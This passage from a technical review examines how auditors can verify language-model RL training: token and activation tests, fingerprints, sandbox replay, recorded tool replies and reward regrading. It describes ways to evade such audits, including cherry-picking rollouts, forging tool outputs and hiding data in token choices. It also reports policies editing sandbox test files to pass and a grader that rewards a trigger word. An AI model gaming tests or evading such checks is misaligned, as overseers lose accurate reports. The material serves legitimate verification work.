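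More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest configurations. But models with minor faults often matched on more than 95% of tokens, so the verifier has to gather evidence over many tokens. With the two 8-billion-parameter models, detecting 4-bit weights or a wrong seed took about 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000. These figures assume the verifier may wrongly flag 1% of honest batches.

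Detection also depends on the range of setups that the verifier accepts as honest. When the chips, division of the model and software all matched the developer's, the test caught every fault in all three models within a few thousand tokens. When the honest baseline covered several types of setup, the test on Qwen3-30B-A3B could no longer reliably detect the higher temperature. It also missed a simulated bug that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Cross-entropy and a version of Token-DiFR that gave more weight to rare large gaps both detected these faults. A verifier should therefore run several tests on the same scoring pass, which adds little computation.

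Deciding what counts as honest is partly a judgment call. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, one common software library with correct settings produced gaps about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. They also suggest a simpler way to set the limit, which is to deliberately introduce a small fault into one reference setup and accept anything that deviates no further. That limit is easy to agree on, but the test will miss any fault of that size.

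Each rollout in the example run has 10,000 tokens, which should be enough to test rollouts individually for most of these faults. However, the experiments used outputs of at most 512 tokens and mixed tokens from many answers. Tokens from one long rollout are less independent, so the verifier would need to recalibrate the test. If it tested all 4,096 rollouts in a step and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, about 41 would fail even if every rollout were honest. The verifier would need a stricter threshold for flagging a rollout, or a second test, such as regeneration, for those that fail.

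The test requires the exact sampling procedure, which is usually a few dozen lines of code. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding. For samplers that are hard to analyze, they propose adding small random errors to the logits, running the sampler perhaps 1,000 times with the same seed, and counting how often the recorded token appears.

Developers also have their own reasons to run such tests. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept its inference service from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. A similar undetected bug during training would make an honest developer's rollouts fail an audit.

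### How much freedom an inexact match leaves

A test that tolerates small gaps leaves the developer some freedom in what to record. Rinberg and colleagues measure this freedom for a different purpose, to stop a compromised server from smuggling out a model's weights in its answers. A position in an answer can carry no hidden information if the seed leaves only one acceptable token there, and at most one bit if it leaves two.

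On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which would slow model theft at least 200-fold. The paper estimates that leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the test. It gives a false-alarm rate below 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions, so a verifier would have to measure the rate on its own honest runs.

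For training, the result means that a developer can do little token-by-token rewriting of a rollout and still pass. But the bound limits only the amount of information, not its effect on training. A single accepted substitution can change the direction of the text that follows.

### Fingerprints of internal activations

Tokens often can't distinguish two slightly different models, because both usually pick the same one. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, differ even when the tokens match. Storing all of them would take too much space, since the final layer alone of an 8-billion-parameter model produces 8,192 bytes per token. Fingerprints reduce the activations to a few bytes, which the developer has to record during generation.

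TOPLOC takes the final layer's activations once every 32 tokens and keeps the 128 largest. Ong and colleagues chose the largest because rounding errors mostly affect small values. TOPLOC then finds a polynomial that maps the position of each of these 128 activations to its value. Storing the polynomial takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space for the full activations.

To check a fingerprint, the verifier scores the text, finds its own 128 largest activations and uses the polynomial to look up the recorded values at those positions. Each value consists of an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8.

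Ong and colleagues set these limits after measuring the errors in their experiments:

| Comparison | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different chips or with different attention software | At most 28 |
| Same model with a short hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Every fingerprint from the declared model and prompt passed, and every one from a different model or an altered prompt failed. The models tested included Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size as the example run's model. The tests used answers of 512 tokens, and errors grow somewhat as text gets longer, so the limits would need checking on rollouts of 10,000 tokens.

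Researchers disagree about how well TOPLOC detects reduced precision. A report on INTELLECT-2, a training run that used TOPLOC, describes the method as reliably detecting quantized models. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and expect reliable detection only if the developer and verifier use the same type of device and attention software. Karvonen and colleagues blame TOPLOC's use of the same limit for every model. When they calibrated a limit for each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints detected 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens. The fingerprints therefore seem to contain enough information to detect reduced precision, but a verifier shouldn't rely on the standard limit to do so.

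Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, multiplies the activations $a$ by a random matrix $P$ with only a few rows, and records the result. The verifier does the same with its own activations $\hat{a}$ and measures the distance:

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert_2$$

Random projections like this approximately preserve distances, so a few numbers can replace thousands. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache with similar reliability required about 0.3 bytes per token when both sides used the same hardware. It required 7.25 bytes for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the text was generated on an A100 and verified on an H200, where TOPLOC needed 32 bytes.

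The grail proof comes from grail, a decentralized reinforcement learning platform that Miahi and Belilovsky used to test their weight patches. For every token, the software selects the 32 largest dimensions of the model's hidden state, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and produces a four-byte sketch. The tolerance adapts to differences between types of hardware. Miahi and Belilovsky put the proof's strength at about 148 bits of security. One four-byte sketch has 32 bits, so this presumably refers to several tokens together. Such a figure normally measures how hard a proof is to forge by guessing, not how well the test separates two similar models.

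| Test | Extra record | Storage for the example run | Needs the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | None | No |
| Token-DiFR | None | None | Yes |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 330 GB | No |
| Activation-DiFR | About 0.3 to 7 bytes per token | 12 to 300 GB | No |
| Grail proof | 4 bytes per token | 160 GB | No |

Like plausible token probabilities, a matching fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining fingerprints with the seed test. They also argue that fingerprints deter cheating because a provider that used a cheaper model would also have to run the correct one, which removes the saving. This argument applies to a company cutting costs, but not to a developer that wants to hide what it trained on and is willing to pay for extra computation.

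### Telling neighboring policy versions apart

An auditor of reinforcement learning needs to know which version of the policy generated a rollout, but versions one step apart share about 99% of their 16-bit weights. Ong and colleagues warn that slight gradient updates are much harder to detect than a change of model. Karvonen and colleagues did not include an older checkpoint among the faults they tested. Miahi and Belilovsky state that the grail proof prevents workers from submitting rollouts from outdated checkpoints, but they give no error rates to support this in their description of the deployment.

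There is good evidence that testing can detect a different model or a large change in precision, but little evidence that it can detect a wrong version label. A verifier could score the same rollouts under several neighboring versions and see which fits best, pooling many rollouts to detect small differences. A label that is wrong by a step or two may do little harm to training, though it would still prevent an exact replay. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for INTELLECT-2, training on rollouts up to four steps old gave the same rewards as training on fresh ones.

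### Use with untrusted workers

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a real reinforcement learning run that used these tests. The company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming with GRPO. Volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own computers, while a trusted cluster updated the weights. Each step used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the same as in the example run. Generation took about four times as much computation as the updates, so most of the work ran on machines that Prime Intellect didn't control.

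Trusted validators applied these checks:

- **Computation.** Each rollout came with a TOPLOC fingerprint, which the validator compared with its own scoring pass. Producing fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.
- **Sampling.** The validator looked at the probabilities of the chosen tokens. In honest text most are near 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0.
- **Ending.** A rollout had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. This discouraged workers from stopping early to save computation.
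- **Prompts.** A formula based on the worker's address, the step and its number of earlier submissions determined which problems it had to attempt, so it couldn't pick easy ones.
- **Format and values.** Files had to load correctly, and rewards and advantages had to fall within set bounds.

The rule about endings also rejects some genuine rollouts, because the declared model will occasionally sample an end marker that it gave a probability below 0.1. The sampling check is weaker than Token-DiFR because it tests only the overall pattern of probabilities and doesn't check individual tokens against a seed.

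Validators checked a random subset of the submitted files, typically within a minute. Sending new weights to all workers took 14 minutes on average, and the first rollouts arrived about 10 minutes after that. If a file failed, the system rejected it, penalized the worker and removed that worker from the pool. The trusted cluster itself calculated the token probabilities used in the update, so workers couldn't influence training by reporting false probabilities.

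The run shows that checking rollouts is practical during training at this scale. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how many files failed, so we can't tell how much cheating occurred or how much the checks missed.

In the grail deployment, anonymous volunteers generated rollouts for two 7-billion-parameter models, one learning mathematics and the other programming. Validators checked the fingerprints, and the trainer collected verified rollouts about every six minutes. Accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both tasks across three runs each. Miahi and Belilovsky's account of the deployment doesn't give the number of rejected rollouts. The gains show that the accepted rollouts were useful for training, but not that they all came from the declared model.

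Both systems also faced an easier problem than an outside auditor does. The organizers ran the trainer, supplied the weights and chose the rules, so only the workers were untrusted. In an audit, the developer controls all of these, so the verifier has to rely on commitments and its own copy of the software.

### Genuine rollouts chosen from a larger set

A rollout can pass all these tests and still misrepresent the policy. A developer could generate $n$ rollouts and record only the one that ranks highest on some undisclosed measure. The recorded rollout would be a genuine sample with a genuine seed, so testing it alone could not reveal the discarded ones.

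There is a limit to how far this can move the distribution of rollouts. Give every possible rollout a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, so that an ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest of $n$ samples then has the density $nu^{n-1}$, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy's own distribution is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

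If some rollouts tie, the divergence is smaller, so this is an upper bound. For $n = 16$, the bound is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is less than 0.0002 nats per token when spread over 10,000 tokens.

Behavior can change a lot even though this number is small. If 1% of the policy's rollouts show a certain habit, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts shows it is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. A developer who selects such an attempt whenever one appears makes the habit about 15 times as common in the training data. The bound applies to only one policy version at a time. Training on the selected rollouts makes the habit more common in the next version, from which the developer can select again.

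Such selection takes much more computation, which the verifier can look for. Generating 16 times as many rollouts would raise the example run's total computation almost fivefold. The verifier can also generate a fresh sample from the same policy version and compare it with the record. If 40% of recorded rollouts solve a task but only 15% of fresh ones do, the developer has probably been selecting rollouts. This comparison can detect selection only on traits the verifier thinks to measure, such as success rate.

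Agreeing on the seeds beforehand, as suggested for regeneration, is a more direct remedy. For example, each seed could be

$$s = H(r, i, j, k)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $r$ is a random number that both sides agree on before the run, and $i$, $j$ and $k$ number the step, prompt and attempt. With 16 attempts per prompt, only 16 seeds are valid. Token-DiFR can then check that each rollout follows its assigned seed, and since it typically detects a wrong seed within 500 tokens, a 10,000-token rollout should provide ample evidence. INTELLECT-2's formula did this for the choice of problems but not for the random draws in the answers. Rounding still leaves some room for choice unless generation is batch-invariant.

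The verifier also needs a record of discarded rollouts, since honest runs discard some too. INTELLECT-2, for example, kept generating rollouts until it had a full batch of groups whose rewards weren't all equal. If the sealed record marks every attempt number as used or discarded and gives a reason for each discard, the verifier can look for missing numbers and check a sample of the reasons. If the developer dropped a group because its rewards were all equal, the verifier can recompute them. Rollouts that the developer cut off for being slow should generally be longer than the ones it kept. If the text of a discarded attempt is missing, the verifier can generate it from the assigned seed.

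## Tools, simulators and live services

Scoring and regeneration check the tokens the policy wrote and take the tool replies as given. A developer could therefore pass both tests with invented search results or false error messages. How well a verifier can detect this depends on the environment. A deterministic simulator gives the same replies every time, and a code sandbox usually does if it starts from the same files, so the verifier can rerun both. Live websites, changing online services, other companies' models and people may never give the same reply twice, so the verifier has to work from a record of what they returned.

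Tool text affects what a policy learns, even though trainers usually leave it out of the loss. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained to use tools. Its supervised fine-tuning, like the GRPO loss, keeps tool outputs in the context but counts only the model's own tokens in the loss. The tool text still shapes what the policy writes next, and the update makes that writing more or less likely in similar situations. A developer who declares a run on fixing bugs but wants the policy to get better at finding security holes could slip security puzzles into the agent's search results. The policy's answers would be genuine, they would match the assigned seeds, and every update would replay correctly.

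### Deterministic simulators

In a deterministic simulator, the starting settings and the sequence of actions determine everything that follows. The developer doesn't need to store what the policy saw, because the verifier can rebuild it. An early study of this idea is Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss (2022), in *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, who wanted reviewers to be able to check published reward curves without a computing cluster. They store what they call a minimal trace:

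$$(s_{\text{init}}, s_0, a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

Here $s_{\text{init}}$ is the simulator's configuration, including any random seed, $s_0$ is the first state, and $a_0$ to $a_n$ are the actions.

The experiments trained small policies for a million steps each on games and simple control tasks. For the Atari game Pong, the full record of screen images, actions and rewards took up 94 GB, and the minimal trace less than 8 MB. Rebuilding the full record took 321 seconds, or 6% of the training time, mainly because many episodes can run in parallel. The saving is smaller when observations are not much larger than actions. For BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the minimal trace was a third of the size of the full record.

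BipedalWalker was not fully deterministic. Rounding errors changed the result in 5 of 100 repeats, while the other environments had no failures. A verifier should therefore test a simulator for repeatability before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

A minimal trace proves that the recorded actions lead to the recorded observations and rewards, but not that the declared policy chose those actions. In language-model training, some simulators also contain a second model, such as one that plays a customer. If the developer itself runs that model, the verifier can regenerate the model's messages in the same way as the policy's.

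### Why a sandbox gives different results

A code sandbox is an isolated computer, often a software container, in which the agent runs commands and edits files. To check a rollout, the verifier starts the same image, runs the recorded commands in order and compares the outputs. The policy doesn't have to run, so this is usually cheap. But several things can change the output:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
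|---|---|---|
| Clock | A test involving an expiry date passes in March and fails in April | Set the sandbox's clock to the recorded time |
| Time limit | A command takes 58 seconds on one machine and reaches a 60-second limit on another | Record whether the command reached the limit, and apply that outcome |
| Network | A test contacts a website that has since changed | Return the recorded response |
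| Package versions | An install command fetches a newer release | Install from a frozen copy of the package index |
| Random order | A program lists the members of a set in a different order | Fix every random seed, including the one Python uses for hashing |
| Threads | Two threads write to the same file in a different order | Run the threads in a fixed order |

Recording system calls can deal with several of these causes at once. A program gets the time, random bytes, file contents and network data from the operating system through these calls. Record-and-replay software logs the result of each call during the original run and returns the same results during the replay. It also has to control the order in which threads run, which can slow down programs that use many cores. In an audit, a verifier that uses logged results instead of fresh ones cannot detect a false result in the log. This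 matters little for the clock, but it leaves any network data in the log unchecked.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, studied how repeatable sandboxes are because their method for training coding agents depends on restoring them. The method revisits up to four decisions in each rollout. For each decision, it restores the sandbox to its state at that moment, has the policy try a different action and continue to the end, and uses the difference between the two final rewards as the advantage of the original action. If the restored sandbox behaves differently from the original, the advantage includes noise unrelated to the action.

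Before training, they therefore ran each task's reference solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and kept the task only if the same tests passed each time. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one public collection and 9.4% from another. In the first collection, most of the rejected tasks depended on the order of items in a set, on random hashing or on time zones.

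The filter lets through many tests that fail only occasionally. A test that fails one time in ten gives the same result in all three runs with probability

$$0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$$

so the filter would catch only about a quarter of such tests. It also runs only the reference solution, whereas a policy in training runs commands of its own, which might measure a program's speed or print random numbers. And it compares only passes and failures. An audit has to compare the full text of each reply, because the policy read all of it.

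To make network access repeatable, Li and colleagues send every package installation to a mirror that holds fixed versions. When a task's tests contact a website, the researchers' software records the exchange and returns the same response to any later request with the same method, address and content. They exclude a task if a request doesn't match a recording. The remaining differences come mostly from tests that depend on the order in which the file system lists files. Results may also vary with the sandbox software and the operating system's kernel version. A container uses its host machine's kernel, so the developer has to record the kernel version separately from the container image.

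### How much sandbox noise matters

Li and colleagues also added noise deliberately. During replays, they replaced the output of some steps with one drawn from the outputs seen in repeated runs. They then measured how many problems the trained agent solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Replayed steps with a replaced output | One alternative per decision | Two alternatives per decision |
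|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

Ordinary GRPO reached 33.4% with the same amount of computation. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the paper's larger experiments, results varied by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points between random seeds, so the drop at 5% noise could be chance. The experiment also covers only noise that is about as likely to help as to hurt, and errors that always push in one direction wouldn't average out.

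Training seems to tolerate this much noise, but an exact audit would not. If 5% of tool outputs differ at random, the chance of reproducing every output in a rollout with 50 tool calls is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. With 10% noise it is about 0.5%. A verifier should therefore compare outputs call by call instead of failing the whole rollout at the first difference. The replay runs the recorded commands regardless of earlier outputs, so a different duration in a test report does not affect later steps. A difference in the files is more serious because later commands may read them.

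The verifier can locate such a difference faster if the developer saved snapshots, which are copies of the sandbox's state partway through the rollout. A snapshot has to include running programs and their memory as well as files. Otherwise, a web server that the agent started earlier would be missing. In Li and colleagues' system, making and restoring snapshots added 36 seconds to a batch of 64 rollouts that otherwise took 100 seconds. A developer that only needs to satisfy an auditor can usually keep just the starting image and the commands, because replaying from the beginning takes little compute when the policy doesn't have to run.

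### Which differences to ignore

Exact comparison of text fails for trivial reasons, such as a temporary file name or a process number. Davinci-Tool uses a looser comparison when it builds its training data. An agent first explores an environment and reaches some result, such as a changed calendar entry. A model then writes a user request that asks for that result. The system restores the starting state, an agent attempts the request, and the system accepts the attempt if

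$$\phi(s'_H) = \phi(s_H)$$

where $s_H$ is the final state after exploration, $s'_H$ is the final state after the new attempt, and $\phi$ removes details that don't matter to the task, such as timestamps and temporary identifiers. For requests that only look up information, the system checks the tool outputs and the final answer against what the exploration found.

This test suits its purpose because two agents can reach the same correct result by different routes. An audit repeats the same actions, so it can use a stricter test. It needs one because many commands only read data and don't change the final state. If the developer altered the recorded output of a file search, the final states would still match. The verifier should therefore apply a filter like $\phi$ to each reply as well as to the final state.

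The developer and the verifier have to agree on the filter in advance, because the developer can falsify anything it removes. For example, a timestamp is irrelevant in a log file but central to a scheduling task. The filter applies only to the comparison. When the verifier checks the policy's next turn, it has to use the recorded reply exactly as the policy saw it, including the temporary file names.

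### Tool calls and the order of requests

The deterministic mode in verl doesn't support multi-turn agents, and Hu and colleagues give two reasons. First, the code for tool-using agents gives each rollout a random identifier and doesn't pass on the fixed priorities that make scheduling repeatable. Second, tool calls take a different amount of time in each run, which would remain a problem even if the code were fixed.

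Suppose rollouts A and B are both waiting for test results. In the original run, A's tests finish first, so its next request reaches the inference engine before B's. In the second run, B's tests finish first. The engine may batch the requests differently than in the original run or send them to different servers, and verl's seeds depend on the server. Hu and colleagues say this variation in order is inherent to multi-turn agents.

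The problem applies to a developer that starts the same run twice and expects identical results. A verifier checking one rollout can avoid it by using the recorded tool replies. It generates the policy's first turn, compares it with the record, adds the recorded reply and generates the next turn. No tool runs, so there is no waiting. With batch-invariant kernels and a seed assigned to each turn, the policy's text in turn $t$ is

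$$a_t = F(\theta, q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, s_t)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $q$ is the prompt, $o_1$ to $o_{t-1}$ are the tool replies and $s_t$ is the seed. The arrival order of requests has no place in this formula. The verifier can also start each turn from the recorded text before it and check many turns in parallel, so a mismatch in turn 3 doesn't spoil the check of turn 4.

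The developer still has to record the other effects of timing, such as weight changes during a rollout and the members of each batch. While a rollout waits for a slow tool to reply, the engine may delete the rollout's key-value cache to make room for other work, then rebuild it when the reply arrives. If the weights have changed in the meantime, the engine rebuilds the cache with the new weights, so the developer has to log the rebuild as well.

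### What a recorded reply proves

Repeating a request to a live service gives only weak evidence, because a different reply today doesn't show that the recorded one was false. The verifier needs evidence from the time of the original exchange. Forging some kinds of this evidence would require more people to cooperate than forging others.

**The developer's own log** is the easiest record to obtain, but even a sealed log doesn't prove that the service sent a reply it contains, because the developer could have made up the reply before sealing the log.

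**A signed reply** is much stronger. The service signs its response with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature must also cover the request and the time, or the developer could attach a genuine reply to a different request. The main obstacle is that most websites don't sign individual replies, and a developer can't make them start. Signing is more realistic for companies that sell search results or access to models, since a customer could ask for signatures in the contract.

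**A proof of an encrypted web session** doesn't need the website's cooperation. With an ordinary encrypted connection, the developer can check that it is talking to the right website but can't prove this to anyone else. Both ends of the connection hold the same secret keys, so the developer could forge a reply. Some protocols prevent this by splitting the developer's half of the secret between the developer and an independent notary, so that neither can forge a reply alone. The notary doesn't see the contents, but it has to take part in every session live, which adds time and network traffic to what may be millions of requests. The verifier also has to trust that the notary and the developer aren't colluding.

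**Capture at the data-center boundary** records all traffic, whatever service it comes from. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes such a system for agreements between rival states. Devices called network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier picks some hashes to check, and the developer must supply the matching data to an isolated audit room inside the developer's facility. At least three sets of computers check the data there, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if it is the same on every set.

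Cankaya traces an ordinary request to a model through this system, but the system would record the same kind of evidence for a web page fetched by an agent. The tap hashes the page as it arrives, before the developer's software can change it. The taps are deliberately simple and can't detect where one file ends and the next begins, so the developer also supplies an index that links hashes to files. The computers in the audit room can check this index. For encrypted pages, the developer would also have to keep the session keys.

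Boundary capture can reveal replies that a developer left out of its records, which signatures and session proofs cannot do. A developer could send the same search query ten times and record only the reply it prefers. That reply would be genuine and have a valid signature, but the other nine would also have passed through the tap, and the developer would have to account for them.

The tap doesn't show who sent a reply. A developer could alter pages on their way in, using a machine just outside the boundary, or run its own website. For important sources, a verifier would also want a signature or session proof. The system is still a proposal, and Cankaya expects training to be harder to monitor than inference. The boundary might have to surround a whole training cluster, because the links between its chips carry far more data than taps can easily handle. Sandboxes inside the boundary would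 exchange messages with the inference engine without passing a tap, but a verifier can check their replies by rerunning the sandboxes.

The developer has to keep the raw reply, whichever kind of evidence it uses. An agent rarely sees a web page as the server sent it, because the search tool extracts the text and shortens it. The verifier can rerun that tool on the raw page to check that its output matches the text in the rollout. If each rollout in the example run opened two one-megabyte pages, the raw pages would take up about 8 TB.

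### A coding agent, step by step

Suppose the policy has to fix a library that misreads dates. The table covers only the environment's replies. "Rerun" means the verifier produces the reply again. "Recorded" means the verifier has evidence from outside the developer's software, here a network tap. "Trusted" means the verifier has only the developer's log.

| Step | Reply | Treatment | What the verifier does |
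|---|---|---|---|
| Start the sandbox | A set of files and programs | Rerun | Checks the image against its committed hash and starts it |
| Read the date-handling code | 120 lines of text | Rerun | Requires an exact match |
| Run the tests | 2 of 40 fail, in 3.4 seconds | Rerun | Ignores the duration and compares the rest |
| Search the web for the error message | Five results | Recorded | Matches the raw reply to the tap's hashes and reruns the text extraction |
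| Open a forum page | A suggested fix | Recorded | Does the same |
| Install a newer package | An installation report | Rerun | Installs from the frozen package index |
| Edit the code | A list of changed lines | Rerun | Requires an exact match |
| Run the tests again | All 40 pass, in 58 seconds | Rerun, except for the timing | Runs them without the 60-second limit and trusts the log that they finished in time |
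| Ask another company's model to review the fix | "The change looks correct" | Trusted | Confirms only that the log hasn't changed since the developer sealed it |
| Submit | The final files | Rerun | Compares them with the committed hash |

If the developer had written the forum page's advice and served it from outside the boundary, every check in the table would still pass. The reruns would confirm that the fix works, but not where it came from.

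A developer that expects an audit can avoid some of this uncertainty by replacing live services before the run begins. It could save a collection of web pages and have the agent search that copy, so that both web steps could be rerun. It could also replace the outside reviewer with a model that it runs itself. Davinci-Tool goes further with 191 artificial services in areas such as healthcare and banking, and its software can restore their starting states. However, an agent trained only on saved pages and artificial services gets less practice with the changing websites and unexpected failures it will meet in use.

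## Recomputing rewards

After checking the policy's text and the environment's replies, the verifier still has to check each rollout's reward. A developer could leave every rollout intact but score them with a different grader from the one it declared. The rollouts would pass, and so would the update, because the replay calculates the advantages from the recorded rewards. But the policy would learn something other than what the declared grader rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the grader also rewarded wrong answers that contained the trigger word "python". The model trained with this grader solved 0.6% of the tasks on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct grader.

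### One changed reward in a group of eight

When rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, the GRPO advantages simplify to

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

For a group of eight, this gives:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
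| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

If four of eight rollouts succeeded and someone changes the reward of a failed one from 0 to 1, that rollout's advantage goes from −1 to +0.77, so the update makes its text more likely instead of less. The advantages of the four real successes shrink by about a quarter, and those of the three remaining failures grow in magnitude by about a quarter.

Going from no successes to one has a larger effect. The group's rewards previously produced no gradient, and now they produce one dominated by a single rollout with an advantage of +2.65. Without division by the standard deviation, that advantage would be +0.88. Some trainers discard groups whose rewards are all equal, so one changed reward can also determine whether the group enters the batch.

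In the example run, changing 1% of rewards at random would affect about 41 rollouts per step. These rollouts would fall in about 38 of the 256 groups, so about 600 advantages would change.

### What the developer has to keep

The graders in this table run roughly from the easiest to rerun to the hardest:

| Grader | What the developer must keep | What can change the reward in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
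| Exact-match rule | Code, settings, library versions, reference answer | Time limits |
| Test suite | Container image, tests, list of required results, resource limits, network rules | Unstable tests, rebuilt images, missing websites |
| Reward model | Weights, input format, numerical precision, inference software | Rounding |
| Judging model run by the developer | The same, plus the prompt, rubric, seed, sampling settings and full reply | Rounding and sampling |
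| Judging model run by another company | Every request and reply, with the model's name and the time | Any change to the model, or its withdrawal |
| Human rating or user feedback | Instructions, the exact text shown, the rating, the time, a pseudonym for the rater | The person's judgment |

If the developer combines several scores or penalizes long answers, it also has to keep the formula it uses. Developers sometimes fix a grader during a run, so they need to commit to each new version before using it.

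### Exact-match rules

An exact-match rule extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with a reference answer. The same code and settings give the same reward every time, unless the comparison reaches a time limit.

The name of the grading library isn't enough to identify the rule. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four graders, two of which were the same library with different settings. Those two disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Most of the wrongful rejections by both came from spaces and punctuation, such as a period after the answer. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the model's boxed answer is identical to the reference answer, f(x) = 2x, but one grading script rejects it and two others accept it.

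Xin also used a single version of the software that parses mathematical expressions, because its behavior varies between versions, and logged crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. An auditor needs the same distinction, because a comparison that timed out on the developer's machine could finish on the auditor's and change the reward from 0 to 1.

### Test suites

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, measured how often test suites give the same verdict later. They took 1,929 archived results from a coding agent that modifies its own software and reran the tests on the same code changes, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two results varied between reruns. Another 23, or 1.19%, came out the same in all six reruns but differed from the archive:

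- Nine depended on tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated replay couldn't reach.
- Seven changed because someone had revised the list of required tests.
- Seven had no known cause, and disappeared when the researchers repeated the work on a second machine.

Rebuilding the container images changed 16 verdicts, so for a well-maintained suite the main risk is that the new grader differs from the old one. A developer can mostly prevent this by keeping the original image and test list. The reruns averaged about 21 seconds each. At that rate, regrading all 4,096 rollouts from one step would take about 24 hours on one container, or much less if split across many.

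Those tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened. Collections made for training are less reliable, as Li and colleagues found with their repeatability filter. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) describes running the reference solution for each task and retrying failures up to ten times. This removed 56 of 4,578 tasks from one collection, mostly because their tests were sensitive to timing or the network. In another, only 2,232 of 4,703 tasks remained after two passes and a check for tasks that counted as solved before anyone had edited the code. A developer that retries failed tests during training has to record the number of attempts, because a test that passes half the time has a 99.9% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

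Memory limits can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that 5.8% of terminal tasks failed from infrastructure errors when the system stopped any container that exceeded its recommended resources, compared with 0.5% with no limit. These figures cover the agent's whole attempt, not just the final tests, but a test suite that runs out of memory fails in the same way. Limits can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench, for example, changed its time, processor and memory settings in version 4.0.

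A verifier that regrades rollouts without internet access can introduce errors of its own. Ding and colleagues built an offline store of the software packages that each reference solution needed. On tasks chosen because relying on this store was likely to cause problems, the verifier rejected 6 of 15 solutions that had originally passed, because they used other package versions. All six passed once the store included those versions. The verifier should therefore save the packages each rollout used.

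A rerun can also disagree with the record because the policy cheated. Prime Intellect has seen policies in its training runs exploit tests that run in the agent's sandbox, where a policy may find a test file to edit. If the verifier copies only the code changes into a clean container, the tests may fail even though the developer honestly recorded that they passed in the sandbox. Running the tests in both the original final state and a clean container would distinguish this cheating from a false record.

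### Reward models

A reward model reads a rollout and produces a score in one pass. It doesn't sample text, so only rounding can change the result, and the changes are usually small. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) compared scores computed one at a time with those computed in batches of eight. The scores were identical on a CPU and differed by at most 0.0016 on a GPU, using 32-bit arithmetic.

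Lower precision makes the differences larger. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter language model whose output scores were in bfloat16. Changing the batch size from one to eight moved the scores by a median of 0.25 and changed five or six of 225 answers, depending on how the model gave them. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) studied text classifiers, which are closely related to reward models. Switching GPT-2 models from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 changed 2 of 192 labels, while switching to another 16-bit format changed none.

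GRPO can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. Suppose eight rollouts contain the same short answer, but one goes through the reward model in a different batch and scores 0.0016 higher. The standard deviation is also tiny, so dividing by it gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only success in the group. Many trainers add a small constant to the standard deviation, which reduces the effect if the constant is large enough.

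The deterministic mode in verl removes the problem by processing one request at a time. Hu and colleagues chose this approach because the part of vLLM that verl uses for reward models doesn't support batch invariance. Every score then comes from a batch of one, so the additions always happen in the same order. In *Factorized Context Attention*, running the model on one sequence at a time also reproduced earlier results exactly.

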